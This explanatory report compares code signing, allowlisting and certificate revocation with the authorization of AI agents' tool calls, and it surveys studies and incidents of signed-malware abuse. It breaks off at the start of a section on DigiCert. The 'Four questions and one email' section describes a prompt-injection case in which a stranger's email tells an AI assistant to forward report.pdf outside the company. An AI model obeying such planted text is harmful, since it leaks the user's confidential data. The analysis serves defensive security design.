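# What code signing and allowlisting teach about authorizing AI model actions

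## How signing and allowlisting work, and how they are applied to AI agents

Code signing and allowlisting are long-established ways of controlling what software a computer runs. In code signing, a publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to a program, and a computer can check who signed the program and whether it has changed since. In allowlisting, which security agencies also call application control, an administrator lists the approved programs and the computer blocks all others. Administrators often combine the two, because an allowlist can admit programs by the name on their signature.

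Both ideas now have counterparts for AI agents. An agent is an AI model that chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out through software, for example by reading a mailbox, querying a database or making a payment. Developers give agents signed identities, lists of approved tools and access tokens with limited scope. Each supports an authorization gate, which is a check that allows or refuses an action before it takes effect. Most of these gates are identity-based, meaning that the decision depends on who or what is making the request, or where it came from, rather than on what the request will do. Agents are difficult for these gates to handle because the same action by the same agent can be harmless in one situation and damaging in another.

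### How a publisher signs a program

To sign code, a publisher first generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but cannot feasibly produce one without the private key.

A public key doesn't show who owns it, so a company called a certificate authority (CA) checks publishers' identities and issues certificates that tie their keys to their names. CAs follow the *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) from the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body of CAs and software makers. For an ordinary company certificate, the CA must confirm the company's legal identity and address through a government agency, a reliable third-party database, a site visit or a letter from someone such as a lawyer or accountant. It must also confirm that the person requesting the certificate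 is authorized to do so, using contact details it has checked independently of that person. If the company is less than three years old, the CA checks that person's identity too. Extended validation, a stricter grade, requires further evidence that the company physically exists and does business, and someone who gathered none of the evidence must review the whole file.

None of this involves examining the program. One certificate can cover any number of releases, including ones the publisher has not yet written, and the rules state that certificates identify "only the publisher of software". A CA must refuse a new certificate to anyone it has found to have intentionally signed malicious code, but this is still a judgement about the applicant's past conduct.

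With a certificate in hand, the publisher signs each release. CASC (2016), a trade group of CAs, sets out the sequence. Signing software first passes the file through a hash function, which turns input of any size into a short digest of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). Altering a single character of the file gives a different digest, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same one. The publisher then signs the digest and not the whole file, because public-key algorithms are slow on large objects. In symbols,

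s = Sign(private key, H(file))

where H is the hash function and s the signature. The publisher ships the file, s and the certificate together.

Verification happens on the user's machine, at download, installation or launch. The operating system, or whatever other software does the checking, goes through roughly these steps:

1. It computes H(file) afresh from the copy it received.
2. It takes the public key from the certificate and checks that s is a valid signature on that digest. If one byte of the file has changed, this step fails.
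3. It traces the certificate back to a root certificate that the platform already trusts. Otherwise anyone could write a certificate in any name.
4. It checks the certificate's dates, and whether the CA has since revoked it.

According to *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards agency NIST, a valid signature assures the recipient that nobody has modified the code since it was signed, and identifies who controlled the code at that time. Windows then shows the user a verified developer. If the signature is missing or invalid, Windows warns that the developer is unknown. Malware can also be shown as coming from a verified developer. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, traced signed malicious files to 43,286 abused certificates, though many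 of those signatures would fail verification.

Anyone who obtains a publisher's private key can sign as that publisher, and the four steps above will still succeed. Since June 2023, the CA rules have therefore required publishers to keep the key in tamper-resistant hardware, either their own or a cloud provider's.

### Timestamps and revocation

Code-signing certificates expire. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025), which Microsoft proposed, cut their maximum life from 39 months to 460 days for certificates issued from 1 March 2026. People keep programs for much longer than that. If a signature expired with its certificate, a sound, unchanged program would trigger warnings within about 15 months of its release.

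The remedy is a timestamp from a timestamp authority, a service with a reliable clock. After signing, the publisher's software sends the signature s to the authority, which signs a statement that s existed at that time and returns it for the publisher to attach. Microsoft's *Time Stamping Authenticode Signatures* likens the service to a notary. The comparison also fits because the authority receives only the signature, not the program, so it can confirm only the date.

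With a timestamp, what matters is whether the certificate was valid on the day of signing, not whether it is valid today. Suppose the certificate runs from date a to date b, the timestamp puts the signing at date t, and the CA has possibly revoked the certificate from date r. The signature is good if

a ≤ t ≤ b, and also t < r if there is a revocation.

That condition doesn't depend on today's date, so the signature can remain valid after the certificate expires. Without a timestamp, the verifier has no trustworthy value for t, because a thief holding an expired key could set the clock back. The verifier then has to use today's date instead.

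In October 2012, Microsoft had to start re-signing and redistributing files, beginning with four security updates, because their timestamps were badly formed and some of the signing keys were due to expire within months (Microsoft, 2012). Certificates from Microsoft's current signing service last only three days, according to the developer blog West Wind, so Microsoft's *Trusted Signing certificate management* describes the timestamp as critical. The short lifetime limits how long a stolen key is useful, and the timestamp means that a signature made during those three days can stay valid for years.

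A CA revokes a certificate by publishing a notice that nobody should trust it from a stated date onwards. Under the CA/Browser Forum rules, the CA must do this within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that the key was stolen, or reasonable assurance that someone used the certificate to sign malicious code. Users' computers may continue to trust the certificate for longer, because the CA need only reissue its list of revoked certificates every seven days, and a response from its online status service can remain current for up to ten days. The CA may also delay revocation if a software supplier asks for a delay because immediate revocation would break too much.

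It is hard to choose an r that blocks malware without also voiding honest signatures. Suppose a thief copies a publisher's key and signs malware with it on 20 August. The CA learns of the theft later and sets r at 1 September. The malware's timestamp falls before r, so the malware still passes the check. Setting r at 1 August would catch it, but would also void anything the publisher honestly signed during August. Under the rules, CAs should back-date r where appropriate and aim for the earliest date of suspected compromise, but this helps only to the extent that investigators can work out when the theft happened.

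### Allowlisting

Antivirus software blocks programs it identifies as malicious and lets the rest run. An allowlist lets only approved programs run, so unknown ones are blocked. In NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) judged that allowlisting can be much more effective than antivirus software against unfamiliar malware, because attackers increasingly tailor their programs to the target, leaving no known sample to match. The difficulty is deciding how to identify an approved program.

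A hash rule approves one exact file, regardless of its name, location or signature. According to Microsoft's *Understanding the file hash rule condition in AppLocker*, every security update changes the file's hash, so an administrator has to update the rule by hand each time. Until the new hash is added, the updated software is blocked. Old hashes also have to be removed, because otherwise outdated versions with known vulnerabilities can still run.

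A publisher rule approves any file with a valid signature from a named publisher. The organisation has to update the rule only when it takes on a new supplier or an existing supplier changes its signing key, but the rule doesn't work for unsigned files. Sedgewick and colleagues note that it assumes every program from a trusted publisher deserves trust, which "may be faulty" because the organisation may want only one of a supplier's several products, and old vulnerable versions carry the same publisher name. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing application control* (2011) calls for narrower rules that check the product name as well as the publisher's. Microsoft's *Understanding AppLocker rule condition types* describes rules that also specify the version, though these may need changing with each new release.

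The easiest rule to maintain approves everything in a folder, but it is also the weakest, because anyone who can write to the folder can run whatever they like. The Australian Cyber Security Centre accepts folder rules only where file permissions prevent unauthorised changes. Its sample settings approve the main Windows folder but exclude several subfolders, including the one for temporary files. The centre does not accept rules based on file names, because names are easy to change.

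Most products offer ways to reduce the work. An administrator can name a trusted updater, such as the organisation's patching software, and whatever it installs joins the list automatically. The organisation is then trusting the updater to choose what goes on the list. Products also usually have an audit mode, which logs unlisted programs but lets them run, and Sedgewick and colleagues strongly advise a trial in that mode before enforcement. They still expect an organisation to need dedicated staff. Even a well-kept list contains programs that an attacker can misuse. Security people call it "living off the land" when an attacker does harm with software already installed and approved on the victim's machine. The Australian guidance recommends a separate blocklist for Microsoft programs suited to such attacks.

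### Agents, tools and tokens

An agent affects the outside world through tool calls, which are requests to outside software to do things such as send an email or run a command. The model writes the tool's name and inputs, and the application running the agent sends the request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024, is a common standard for these connections. A service offers its functions through an MCP server, and the application sends calls to it through an MCP client. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) explains that once someone has configured the connections, the agent chooses which servers and functions to use for the goal in its prompt. By July 2026, MCP's main software kits had nearly half a billion downloads a month, according to the company blog IntuitionLabs.

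Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses access tokens to control access to a server. It builds on OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see a person's calendar. When a client sends a request without a token, the MCP server refuses it and points the client to an authorization server. The client opens a browser page there, the user approves, and the authorization server issues a token that the client must attach to every later request. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as files:read or files:write. The MCP server must check that the token is valid and was issued for that particular server, so that a token for a calendar server can't also be used on a payroll server.

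Clients should request only the scopes they need, following the principle of least privilege. If an agent later attempts something its token does not cover, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, and the client can then request a token with broader permissions. The new request should include the scopes from earlier ones, so permissions can accumulate over a long task. The specification's reach is limited because authorization is optional, and because a server running on the user's machine and connected by direct input and output should take its credentials from the local environment instead of following the token procedure.

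A corporate security department would find little of this new. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), written for the foundation that now looks after the protocol, presents the protocol's latest changes as established access-control practice applied to agents.

Code signing has been applied to AI agents more directly, in systems where agents deal with one another. An agent identifies itself with an agent card, a digital identity document, and Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes a design that checks the card twice. The first check, made while the agent is running, ties the card to the software presenting it. The second uses a provenance attestation, a signed record of where a piece of software came from, including its source code and the process that built it. An automated build system proves its identity to a CA and receives a certificate that lasts minutes. It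 signs the card together with a record of the source repository, the exact revision and the build workflow, then discards the key. A public log that nobody can edit keeps a record of the signing. The provenance record follows SLSA, a framework that also grades build processes by how well they resist tampering.

This leaves no long-lived key to steal, which is an improvement on ordinary signing. Red Hat acknowledges that neither check proves an agent has the skills its card advertises. Cards without a provenance signature still pass, even in enforcement mode, so that older agents keep working. Someone able to tamper with a card might therefore be able to get it through by removing its signature.

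The parts of the older systems and the newer ones line up fairly well, with some differences that matter later.

| Software | AI agents | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Agent operator, the person or company running the agent | A publisher can inspect the finished program before signing; an operator cannot know in advance every step an agent will choose |
| Certificate | Agent credential, such as a signed agent card or an access token | A certificate identifies the publisher and grants nothing; a token carries permissions |
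| Approved program | Approved tool | A hash rule fixes every byte of a program; the model writes the inputs to a tool afresh for each call |
| Revocation | Withdrawal of access | News of a revocation has to reach every computer that might run the program; a server can itself refuse an agent's next call |

### Four questions and one email

Talk of "trusted" software or a "trusted" agent tends to run together four separate questions about a program or a tool call:

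- Is it unaltered?
- Who is behind it?
- Do the rules permit it?
- Will it do harm here?

A signature check answers the first question, but its answer to the second is only as reliable as the certificate authority's vetting. An allowlist or a token scope answers the third, often by relying on the answer to the second, as a publisher rule does. The fourth is a different kind of question. The closest mechanism is revoking a certificate for signing malicious code, but that happens only after someone has discovered that the code is malicious.

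An organisation can partly answer the fourth question for an ordinary program by testing the program before listing it. A hash rule then guarantees that people run the same file that was tested. Approving a tool for an agent gives no such guarantee, because the agent may use exactly the tool that the organisation tested to send a new attachment to a new recipient for a new reason. Whether this causes harm depends on the circumstances, even when the action and the actor are the same.

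Suppose an agent works in a company's mailbox. Its token has a scope for sending email, and the mail tool is on the approved list. The agent sends report.pdf to an address outside the company.

The user may have asked the agent to send report.pdf to that address because it belongs to the company's auditor. Or the user may have asked only for a summary of the morning's mail, and one message, from a stranger, told any AI assistant to forward report.pdf to the address. The second case is a prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. This works because the user's request and the stranger's message both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which text has the authority to instruct it.

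The tool call can be identical in both cases, even though one email does the job properly and the other leaks the report. Nobody has altered the agent or the tool, the company's own agent is making the request, and the token permits it. A mail server could require a separate permission for outside addresses, since the Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to determine the required scopes from the details of a request. Withholding that permission would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the agent from sending the report to the auditor.

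## Measurements of signed malware

Windows has checked program signatures since Windows 2000, so there is a long record of attempts to get around the check. Five studies published between 2015 and 2026 used this record to count signed malware, work out how attackers obtained the signatures, and see how certificate authorities responded. The study by Zhao and colleagues is the largest and most recent.

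### Sorting three million signed files

Zhao and colleagues drew on two collections. One was VirusShare, a public store of malware that released 6.9 million files between October 2020 and October 2024. After filtering, only 176,968 of these were signed Windows programs. The other belonged to a security company, which had gathered 3.8 million signed files since 2006 from its customers' computers and from exchanges with other firms. The researchers scanned everything with VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through dozens of antivirus products, and kept the 3,216,113 files that at least three products flagged as malicious.

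More than half of these, 1,885,275 files, were potentially unwanted programs, such as adware and installers that bundle other software. These programs generally do less harm than trojans or ransomware, and their makers often sign them under their own names. The other 1,330,838 files were malware in the stricter sense, and most of the study's results concern only these files.

The researchers then sorted the files by how the attacker got the signature. They first checked each file with SignTool, Microsoft's signature-checking program. If SignTool found no recognisable signature, or one that didn't match the file, they recorded an invalid signature. An attacker can produce one without a key by copying the signature from a legitimate program. If the signature matched but the certificate led back to a root that Windows doesn't trust, they recorded an untrusted certificate, which attackers can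 make themselves.

Whoever signed the remaining files could use a private key with a certificate from a real CA. SignTool cannot show how they got it, so the researchers used the reasons that CAs publish when they revoke certificates. They took "key compromise" to mean that the key was stolen, and "privilege withdrawn" to mean that an attacker had obtained the certificate directly from the CA. For the "privilege withdrawn" cases, they looked up the company named in the certificate in OpenCorporates, a database of company registrations. If the company existed, they concluded that the attacker had stolen its identity, and if it didn't, that the attacker had invented it.

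For malware alone, the results were as follows. A few files count twice because they carry two signatures.

| Kind of abuse | Malware files | Certificates | What Windows shows the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid signature | 1,092,762 | 15,539 | Unknown developer |
| Untrusted certificate | 9,872 | 7,989 | Unknown developer |
| Stolen key | 7,010 | 238 | Verified developer |
| Stolen identity | 2,933 | 184 | Verified developer |
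| Fake identity | 1,071 | 114 | Verified developer |
| Certificate from a real CA, kind of abuse unknown | 217,469 | 11,261 | Verified developer |

About 82% of the signed malware had an invalid signature and would have failed the Windows check. About 17%, or 228,206 files, had a signature made with a certificate from a real CA. Some of those signatures have since become invalid, because the CA revoked the certificate or because the certificate expired and the file had no timestamp. When the researchers ran SignTool with revocation checking on, 91,346 of these 228,206 files (two in five) still passed.

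The breakdown by stolen key, stolen identity and fake identity is much weaker evidence. Most of the certificates had no published revocation reason. Even after extending each label to certificates with the same key or a similar company name, the researchers could classify only 536 of the 11,797 certificates that had signed malware. The table therefore can't show whether stolen keys are more common than fake identities.

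The published revocation reasons are sometimes wrong. *Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) found that two CAs gave "key compromise" as the reason even for certificates that they had probably been tricked into issuing. OpenCorporates covered only about 90% of the 50 companies that Zhao and colleagues checked by hand, so some of the "fake" companies may be real ones whose names an attacker used.

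With that caution, the time to detection seems to differ among the three kinds. On average, 51 days passed between the signing of a malware file and its first detection on VirusTotal. The average was 66 days for stolen keys, 39 for fake identities and 25 for stolen identities. Files signed with stolen keys may go undetected longest because the key comes with a real software publisher's track record. Individual files may vary a lot around these averages, though. In the 2015 sample, Kotzias and colleagues found that timestamped files took an average of 19.8 days to reach VirusTotal, but the median was 1.3 days because a few files took years.

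After the theft, 78% of the stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless software, presumably because the owners had not noticed and kept releasing their products. Harmless and malicious files then had valid signatures from the same key under the same company name, so checking the publisher's identity could not distinguish them.

### How one holder gets many certificates

Revoking one certificate may not stop its holder, who may have others. Zhao and colleagues grouped certificates that shared a public key or had nearly the same company name, using GPT-4 to judge whether two names meant the same company. Across malware and unwanted programs, 13,747 of the 23,252 certificates from real CAs, or 59%, belonged to a holder with more than one. The largest group, which signed mainly unwanted programs, had 784 certificates from 25 CAs under 337 names.

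The 59% overstates deliberate evasion because it includes ordinary renewals and cases where a thief took several certificates from one victim. Many of the names also differ only trivially, such as in capitalization, a comma, or the use of "OOO", the Russian equivalent of "LLC", and some of these differences could be clerical. Other changes look meant to deceive. Some applicants replaced a capital I with a lower-case L, or an ordinary space with a special character that looks the same on screen, so that two names that look identical would not match in a computer search.

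One holder obtained 18 certificates from the CA Sectigo. After antivirus products detected the first of the holder's signed malware in June 2021, Sectigo revoked the two earliest certificates. The holder then obtained the other 16 under fake identities, and Sectigo eventually revoked seven of those. The rules require CAs to turn away known malware signers, but a CA can only do this if it recognises them when they apply again.

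The quality of company records also matters. CAs told the researchers that they often confirm a company's existence from local government data and commercial databases, whose reliability varies by country. Russia, Armenia and Vietnam accounted for the most fake-identity certificates, although Armenia ranked only 85th and Vietnam 48th among the home countries of harmless publishers. This comparison is based on a small number of certificates, but it is consistent with what the CAs said.

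Attackers who get certificates directly from CAs also tend to buy the cheapest kind. Of the certificates that Zhao and colleagues attributed to stolen or fake identities, 84% ran for one year, compared with 29% of those on harmless software. Higher prices may not deter attackers, however. Across the ten largest CAs, the researchers found no significant relationship between the one-year price and the number of abused certificates (p = 0.262), though with only ten CAs, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Abuse still varied between CAs. Sectigo, COMODO and WoSign issued a larger share of the abused certificates than of those on harmless software, while Microsoft issued a smaller share.

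### Earlier studies, 2015 to 2018

The 2015 study was mostly about adware. Kotzias and colleagues examined 142,513 signed files that more than three antivirus products had flagged, and 88% to 95% were unwanted programs, depending on how they were classified. Including files whose certificates had since expired or been revoked, 99.8% of the unwanted programs and 37% of the malware had once had a valid signature.

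The gap suggests that identity checks hindered malware authors but did little to stop adware companies, which could often give a CA genuine company details. The adware operation OutBrowse, for example, used 40 companies in six countries to obtain 97 certificates from five CAs, at an estimated cost of $27,300.

*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) looked for malware, excluding unwanted programs, in data from computers running Symantec's antivirus software. It counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products called it malicious, which reduced 153,853 signed files to 325. Of these, 189 had proper signatures, made with 111 certificates. The paper attributed 72 of the certificates to theft, 22 to impostors using the name of a real company or person, and 5 to shell companies.

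To identify stolen certificates, the researchers looked for ones that had signed both harmless software and malware. They reasoned that a malware author who had obtained a certificate from a CA would have no motive to sign anything harmless with it, so a mixture suggested that a thief and the rightful owner were both using the key.

In *Issued for Abuse*, Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018) searched 28 internet forums and dozens of black-market websites and found four leading sellers of code-signing certificates. The sellers charged $350 to $1,000 for ordinary certificates and $1,600 to $3,000 for the stricter extended validation certificates. One seller's online shop sold 41 certificates for a total of $16,150 in the 104 days the researchers watched it.

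Much of the demand came from people trying to get past SmartScreen, a Windows filter that warns users about unfamiliar programs. A validly signed program can still trigger the warning if its certificate is an ordinary one with no track record. One seller said 2,000 to 3,000 installations of harmless software would stop the warning, and another charged $800 instead of $400 for a certificate that already had a reputation. A certificate could therefore have signed harmless files and then malware without having been stolen.

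Kozák and colleagues used timing to distinguish stolen certificates from those bought to sign malware. They expected thefts to be spread fairly evenly over a certificate's life, whereas a buyer would be likely to use the certificate soon. Among 603 abused certificates with timestamped files, about 45% were used to sign malware within a month of issue. This is indirect evidence that some were bought, because theft alone would be unlikely to produce such an early peak.

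They also found five certificates in their malware collection that probably came from the online shop. All five had the CA and publisher country that the seller advertised, and the CA had issued each on a day when the shop added a matching certificate to its stock. If issue dates were random, the chance of all five matching the shop's stock dates would be about 1 in 200,000.

Zhao and colleagues used the CAs' own revocation reasons instead of the 2017 rule to identify stolen certificates. Their finding that most stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless software therefore doesn't follow from how they defined theft, but it does depend on the CAs having given the right reason.

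### How often and how quickly CAs revoke

In the 2026 study, CAs had revoked 2,072 (17.56%) of the 11,797 certificates that signed malware. The 2015 figures were similar, at 17% for malware and 15% for unwanted programs. In 2017, Kim and colleagues found that CAs had revoked 27 of 111 certificates (24%).

The samples in the 2017 and 2026 studies differ too much to show that CAs became worse at revocation. The 2017 study counted only files that at least 20 antivirus products detected, whereas the 2026 study required only three. Malware that 20 products detect is well known, so someone is more likely to have reported its certificate. The 2017 study also dropped any file if more than a tenth of its antivirus labels were for unwanted software, while the 2026 study counted a file as malware unless at least half were. The 2017 sample was small too, and a standard 95% confidence interval around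 its 27 out of 111 certificates runs from about 17% to 33%, which only just includes the 2026 figure.

The share of signed malware with a signature from a real CA varies even more, from 37% in 2015 to 58% in 2017 and 17% in 2026. Much of this variation probably comes from how the researchers chose their files. The 2017 researchers, for instance, first discarded files without a full certificate chain, which would have removed many crude forgeries.

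*The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) measured delays in revoking certificates used to sign malware. A revocation list gives the date from which a certificate is void but not the date when the CA published the revocation, so the researchers downloaded 215 lists every day for about five months in 2017. They could measure the delay for 254 revoked certificates. On average, the CA published the revocation 171.4 days after the malware first appeared on VirusTotal, and the median was 38 days.

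At the time, the rules generally gave a CA seven days to revoke a certificate after someone alerted it to the abuse. Part of the delay may be that nobody alerted the CA. The figures also leave out certificates that CAs never revoked, which were the majority in each of these samples. Kozák and colleagues reported that sellers on the underground forums told customers that revocation "takes ages".

Investigators also miss many abused certificates altogether. The 2018 revocation study estimated how many by a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. If one source finds n₁ certificates, a second finds n₂, and p of them appear in both, the total is roughly

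N = n₁ × n₂ / p

A small overlap between two sources means that each contains only a small part of the total. Using data from Symantec and VirusTotal, Kim and colleagues estimated that there were 2.74 times as many certificates signing malware as the two sources had identified between them. The true number may be higher, because security companies share samples, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

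### Choosing the date

Timestamped signatures made before a revocation's effective date remain valid, so the CA's choice of date determines which files stop working. Suppose a company receives a certificate on 1 January and signs version 1 of its product on 20 January. A thief copies the key and signs malware on 10 March. The company, unaware of the theft, signs version 2 on 5 May. The CA learns about the malware on 15 June. All three files have timestamps.

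| Effective date | Version 1 (20 January) | Malware (10 March) | Version 2 (5 May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January, when the CA issued the certificate | Void | Void | Void |
| 10 March, when the thief signed the malware | Valid | Void | Void |
| 15 June, when the CA found out | Valid | Valid | Valid |

The CA cannot choose a revocation date that invalidates the malware but not version 2, because any date early enough to invalidate a file signed in March also invalidates everything signed later. If the CA chooses 10 March, the company has to sign version 2 again with a new certificate and get it to its customers. That date would also leave valid any undiscovered malicious file the thief signed earlier, for example in February. Choosing 1 January removes that risk but invalidates everything the company ever signed with the certificate.

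The CA faced this choice over Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 whose makers had signed it with a hardware company's key. According to a 2017 study by Kim and colleagues, the CA dated the revocation from the day the malware was signed, which also invalidated the harmless programs the company had signed after that day. The study also found that CAs had revoked 15% of the stolen certificates, 41% of those issued to impostors and four of the five issued to shell companies. The samples are small, but CAs may well hesitate more when revocation would hurt an honest publisher.

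If the certificate holder was an impostor from the start, there are no legitimate files to protect, so the revocation date should be the issue date. Kotzias and colleagues recommended this in 2015 and called it hard revocation. In their 2018 revocation study, Kim and colleagues found that 17% of revocations were hard. In 2026 the figure was 70%, but that sample contained only certificates known to have signed timestamped malicious files.

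CAs still often set revocation dates too late. Zhao and colleagues found this error in 322 of 1,354 revoked certificates (24%), which left 2,792 malicious files valid after revocation. The share in 2017 was almost the same, at 7 of 27. The 2018 study found a lower rate, 45 of the 891 certificates without hard revocation in its detailed analysis, though its summary gives a total of 62. The worst date in that study was 1,019 days too late.

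Some certificates can't be revoked. A CA has to sign its revocation notices, and by default Windows accepts only notices signed with the key of the intermediate certificate that the CA used to issue the abused certificate. Once the intermediate certificate expires, a European standard requires the CA to destroy that key. The CA then can't sign a notice that Windows will accept, but timestamped malware still passes signature checks.

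Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates". Of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates that had signed malware, 3,789 (39%) met the conditions, including 411 from CAs that had closed down. In one case, a certificate issued in 2016 signed more than 60 harmless files and then malware, including a file linked to the hacking group APT27. The CA confirmed that it could no longer revoke the certificate. Windows blocks that file, but other malware signed with the same certificate still passes the signature check.

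A correct revocation notice is also useless if it doesn't reach the user's computer. In the 2018 tests, Windows treated a program as trusted when it could not check whether the CA had revoked its certificate. Thirteen of the revocation lists were unavailable throughout the study, and 788 older certificates gave no address for checking revocation.

### How much malware signing keeps out

All five studies rely on antivirus products to identify malicious signed files. They show how attackers abuse signing, but not how many attackers failed to get a certificate or decided not to try. Measuring that would require a comparison with similar attackers who faced no identity check, which none of the studies includes.

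The studies also don't show how likely a signed program is to be malicious. Zhao and colleagues had 15.2 million harmless signed files for comparison, but the ratio of harmless to malicious files in their data depends on how they collected each set. The counts omit malware that antivirus products fail to detect.

There is still some evidence that the check makes a difference. Most of the signed malware in the 2026 study had invalid signatures, and attackers would have little reason to use those if valid ones were easy to get. Five programs in the study also first appeared with a forged signature and used more sophisticated methods only after VirusTotal detected them.

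But an invalid signature can still help an attacker. In 2017, Kim and colleagues copied signatures from legitimate programs onto five ransomware samples, making ten new files. The signatures did not match the files, yet 34 antivirus products that had detected the original ransomware missed at least one of the altered copies. On average, detection fell by 20.7%. Windows detected that such signatures were invalid, but it let users ignore the warning, and it gave no warning for files that hadn't come from the web and didn't ask for administrator rights. The 82% of signed malware with invalid signatures is therefore not a count of attacks that signing stopped.

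Prices roughly show how much of an obstacle the identity check was. In 2015, Kotzias and colleagues recorded list prices of $172 for a one-year Comodo certificate and $299 for one from Thawte. In 2017, the underground shop charged $350 and $500. Although the prices are two years apart, they suggest that an attacker could avoid the identity check for roughly $200 more than an honest publisher paid, then sign any number of files until the CA revoked the certificate.

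## Incident reports: stolen keys and certificates issued to impostors

Zhao and colleagues studied certificates that had signed malware, and could explain how attackers got them in fewer than one in twenty cases. Incident reports give much more detail because investigators could examine logs and question staff. In most of the cases below, a signature passed every check even though someone other than the named party was behind it.

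These reports can't show how often keys are stolen or certificates are issued to impostors. An incident is reported only if somebody notices it, which is more likely when attackers sign a lot of malware than when a thief signs one program for one target. Nobody can calculate a rate from the reported cases either, because nobody publishes how many impostors the certificate authorities turned away or how many signing keys have stayed safe. Much of the detail also comes from companies describing their own failures.

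### Stuxnet and NVIDIA

Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, installed drivers, which are programs that run with deep access to Windows. Its makers signed them in January 2010 with the key of Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company, so Windows loaded them as Realtek's. A Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, found the worm that June. The CA revoked Realtek's certificate in mid-July. Within days, the antivirus company ESET found a related driver that the revocation didn't affect, because it was signed with the key of JMicron, another Taiwanese chip company. Nobody has publicly established how the attackers got either key.

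In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into the graphics-chip maker NVIDIA, publicly claimed the attack, and leaked two of the company's code-signing certificates with their keys. By early March, researchers were finding malware signed with them. Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them because it makes an exception for old certificates to keep old hardware working. Microsoft's security staff advised administrators to use application control to restrict which NVIDIA drivers could load.

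MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists several other groups that signed malware with stolen certificates, including Kimsuky and OilRig.

### Storm-0558 and the forged login tokens

A signing key can also authenticate people. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token stating who the user is and signs it with a private key. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. The mathematics is the same as in code signing, but the signed message identifies a user instead of containing a program. Anyone who has the key can therefore create a valid token for any user it covers, without knowing a password.

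In 2023, a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge access tokens and read customers' email. The main account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major security incidents. Agents present the same kind of token to MCP servers, and many of those tokens rely on a signature in the same way.

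The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and investigators link to the Chinese government, got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

It succeeded because of two separate failures. One was that Microsoft had left an old key active. It had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and had meant to retire it in March 2021. But staff were replacing consumer keys by hand, and after a major outage linked to that process in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing them at all. It had no alert for old keys that were still active.

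The other failure was in scope, because a consumer key should never have opened a government mailbox. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun publishing the valid keys for its consumer and business systems in one place, but it hadn't adequately updated its token-checking software to tell the two kinds of key apart. The mail service therefore accepted tokens for business accounts that were signed with the consumer key. The Board concluded that the two failures together gave the key access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

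The Model Context Protocol requires each server to accept only tokens issued for it, which guards against a similar mistake. But this protection depends on every server applying the rule correctly, and a forger with the right signing key can write the expected server's name into the token.

#### How the State Department noticed

Every forged token passed the signature check, so the check raised no alarm. The State Department first noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June 2023. The next day, a rule its analysts had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts based on a log of mailbox access. A related rule compared applications' use of the mail system with their normal pattern. Big Yellow Taxi had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated anyway.

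They could do this only because the department paid for a premium licence that included the necessary log. Few if any of the other victims had it, and the Board heard that few organisations analysed the log in detail. By then the group had been in some mailboxes for at least a month, and the Board estimated that the group had access to some of them for six weeks or more in total.

The department told Microsoft on 16 June, the day of the alerts. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and did not realise until 26 June that its identity system had not issued the tokens. (The Board says Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, which is hard to reconcile with the later date.) Once Microsoft had cancelled the key, no legitimate system was using it, so any further attempt to sign with it had to come from the intruders. Those attempts helped Microsoft work out whom they had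 targeted.

Microsoft never established how the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, and in September 2023 it said in a post that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that Windows saves when a system fails. Soon afterwards it realised it had found no crash dump containing the key. It corrected the post in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

#### What would have stopped a forged token

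Microsoft corrected the faulty check, replaced other signing keys and improved its monitoring. The Board recommended several practices to all cloud providers, each already in use by at least one large provider. These practices would not all have helped equally against a thief with the signing key.

The most direct defence would have been to record every token issued and refuse any token not in the record. A forged token would have had a valid signature but no entry. Replacing keys automatically, for example every month, would have made a key from 2016 useless long before 2023. Separate keys for each customer would have confined the damage to one customer, though they would not have prevented the theft.

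The Board also recommended tying each token to a particular session or request, so that someone who copies it can't use it elsewhere. This protects less against someone with the signing key, who may be able to create a new token tied to their own session.

The Board noted that the record of issued tokens doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's identity system. Agents often use tools in this position, where one company runs the tool and another issues the token. An optional OAuth extension lets a service check whether a token is still active, but the service has to contact the issuer each time.

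### DigiCert and the uncollected certificates

In April 2026, attackers obtained code-signing certificates in the names of customers of DigiCert, a large certificate authority. DigiCert had already vetted those customers to the strict extended validation standard, and nothing suggests that it vetted them badly.

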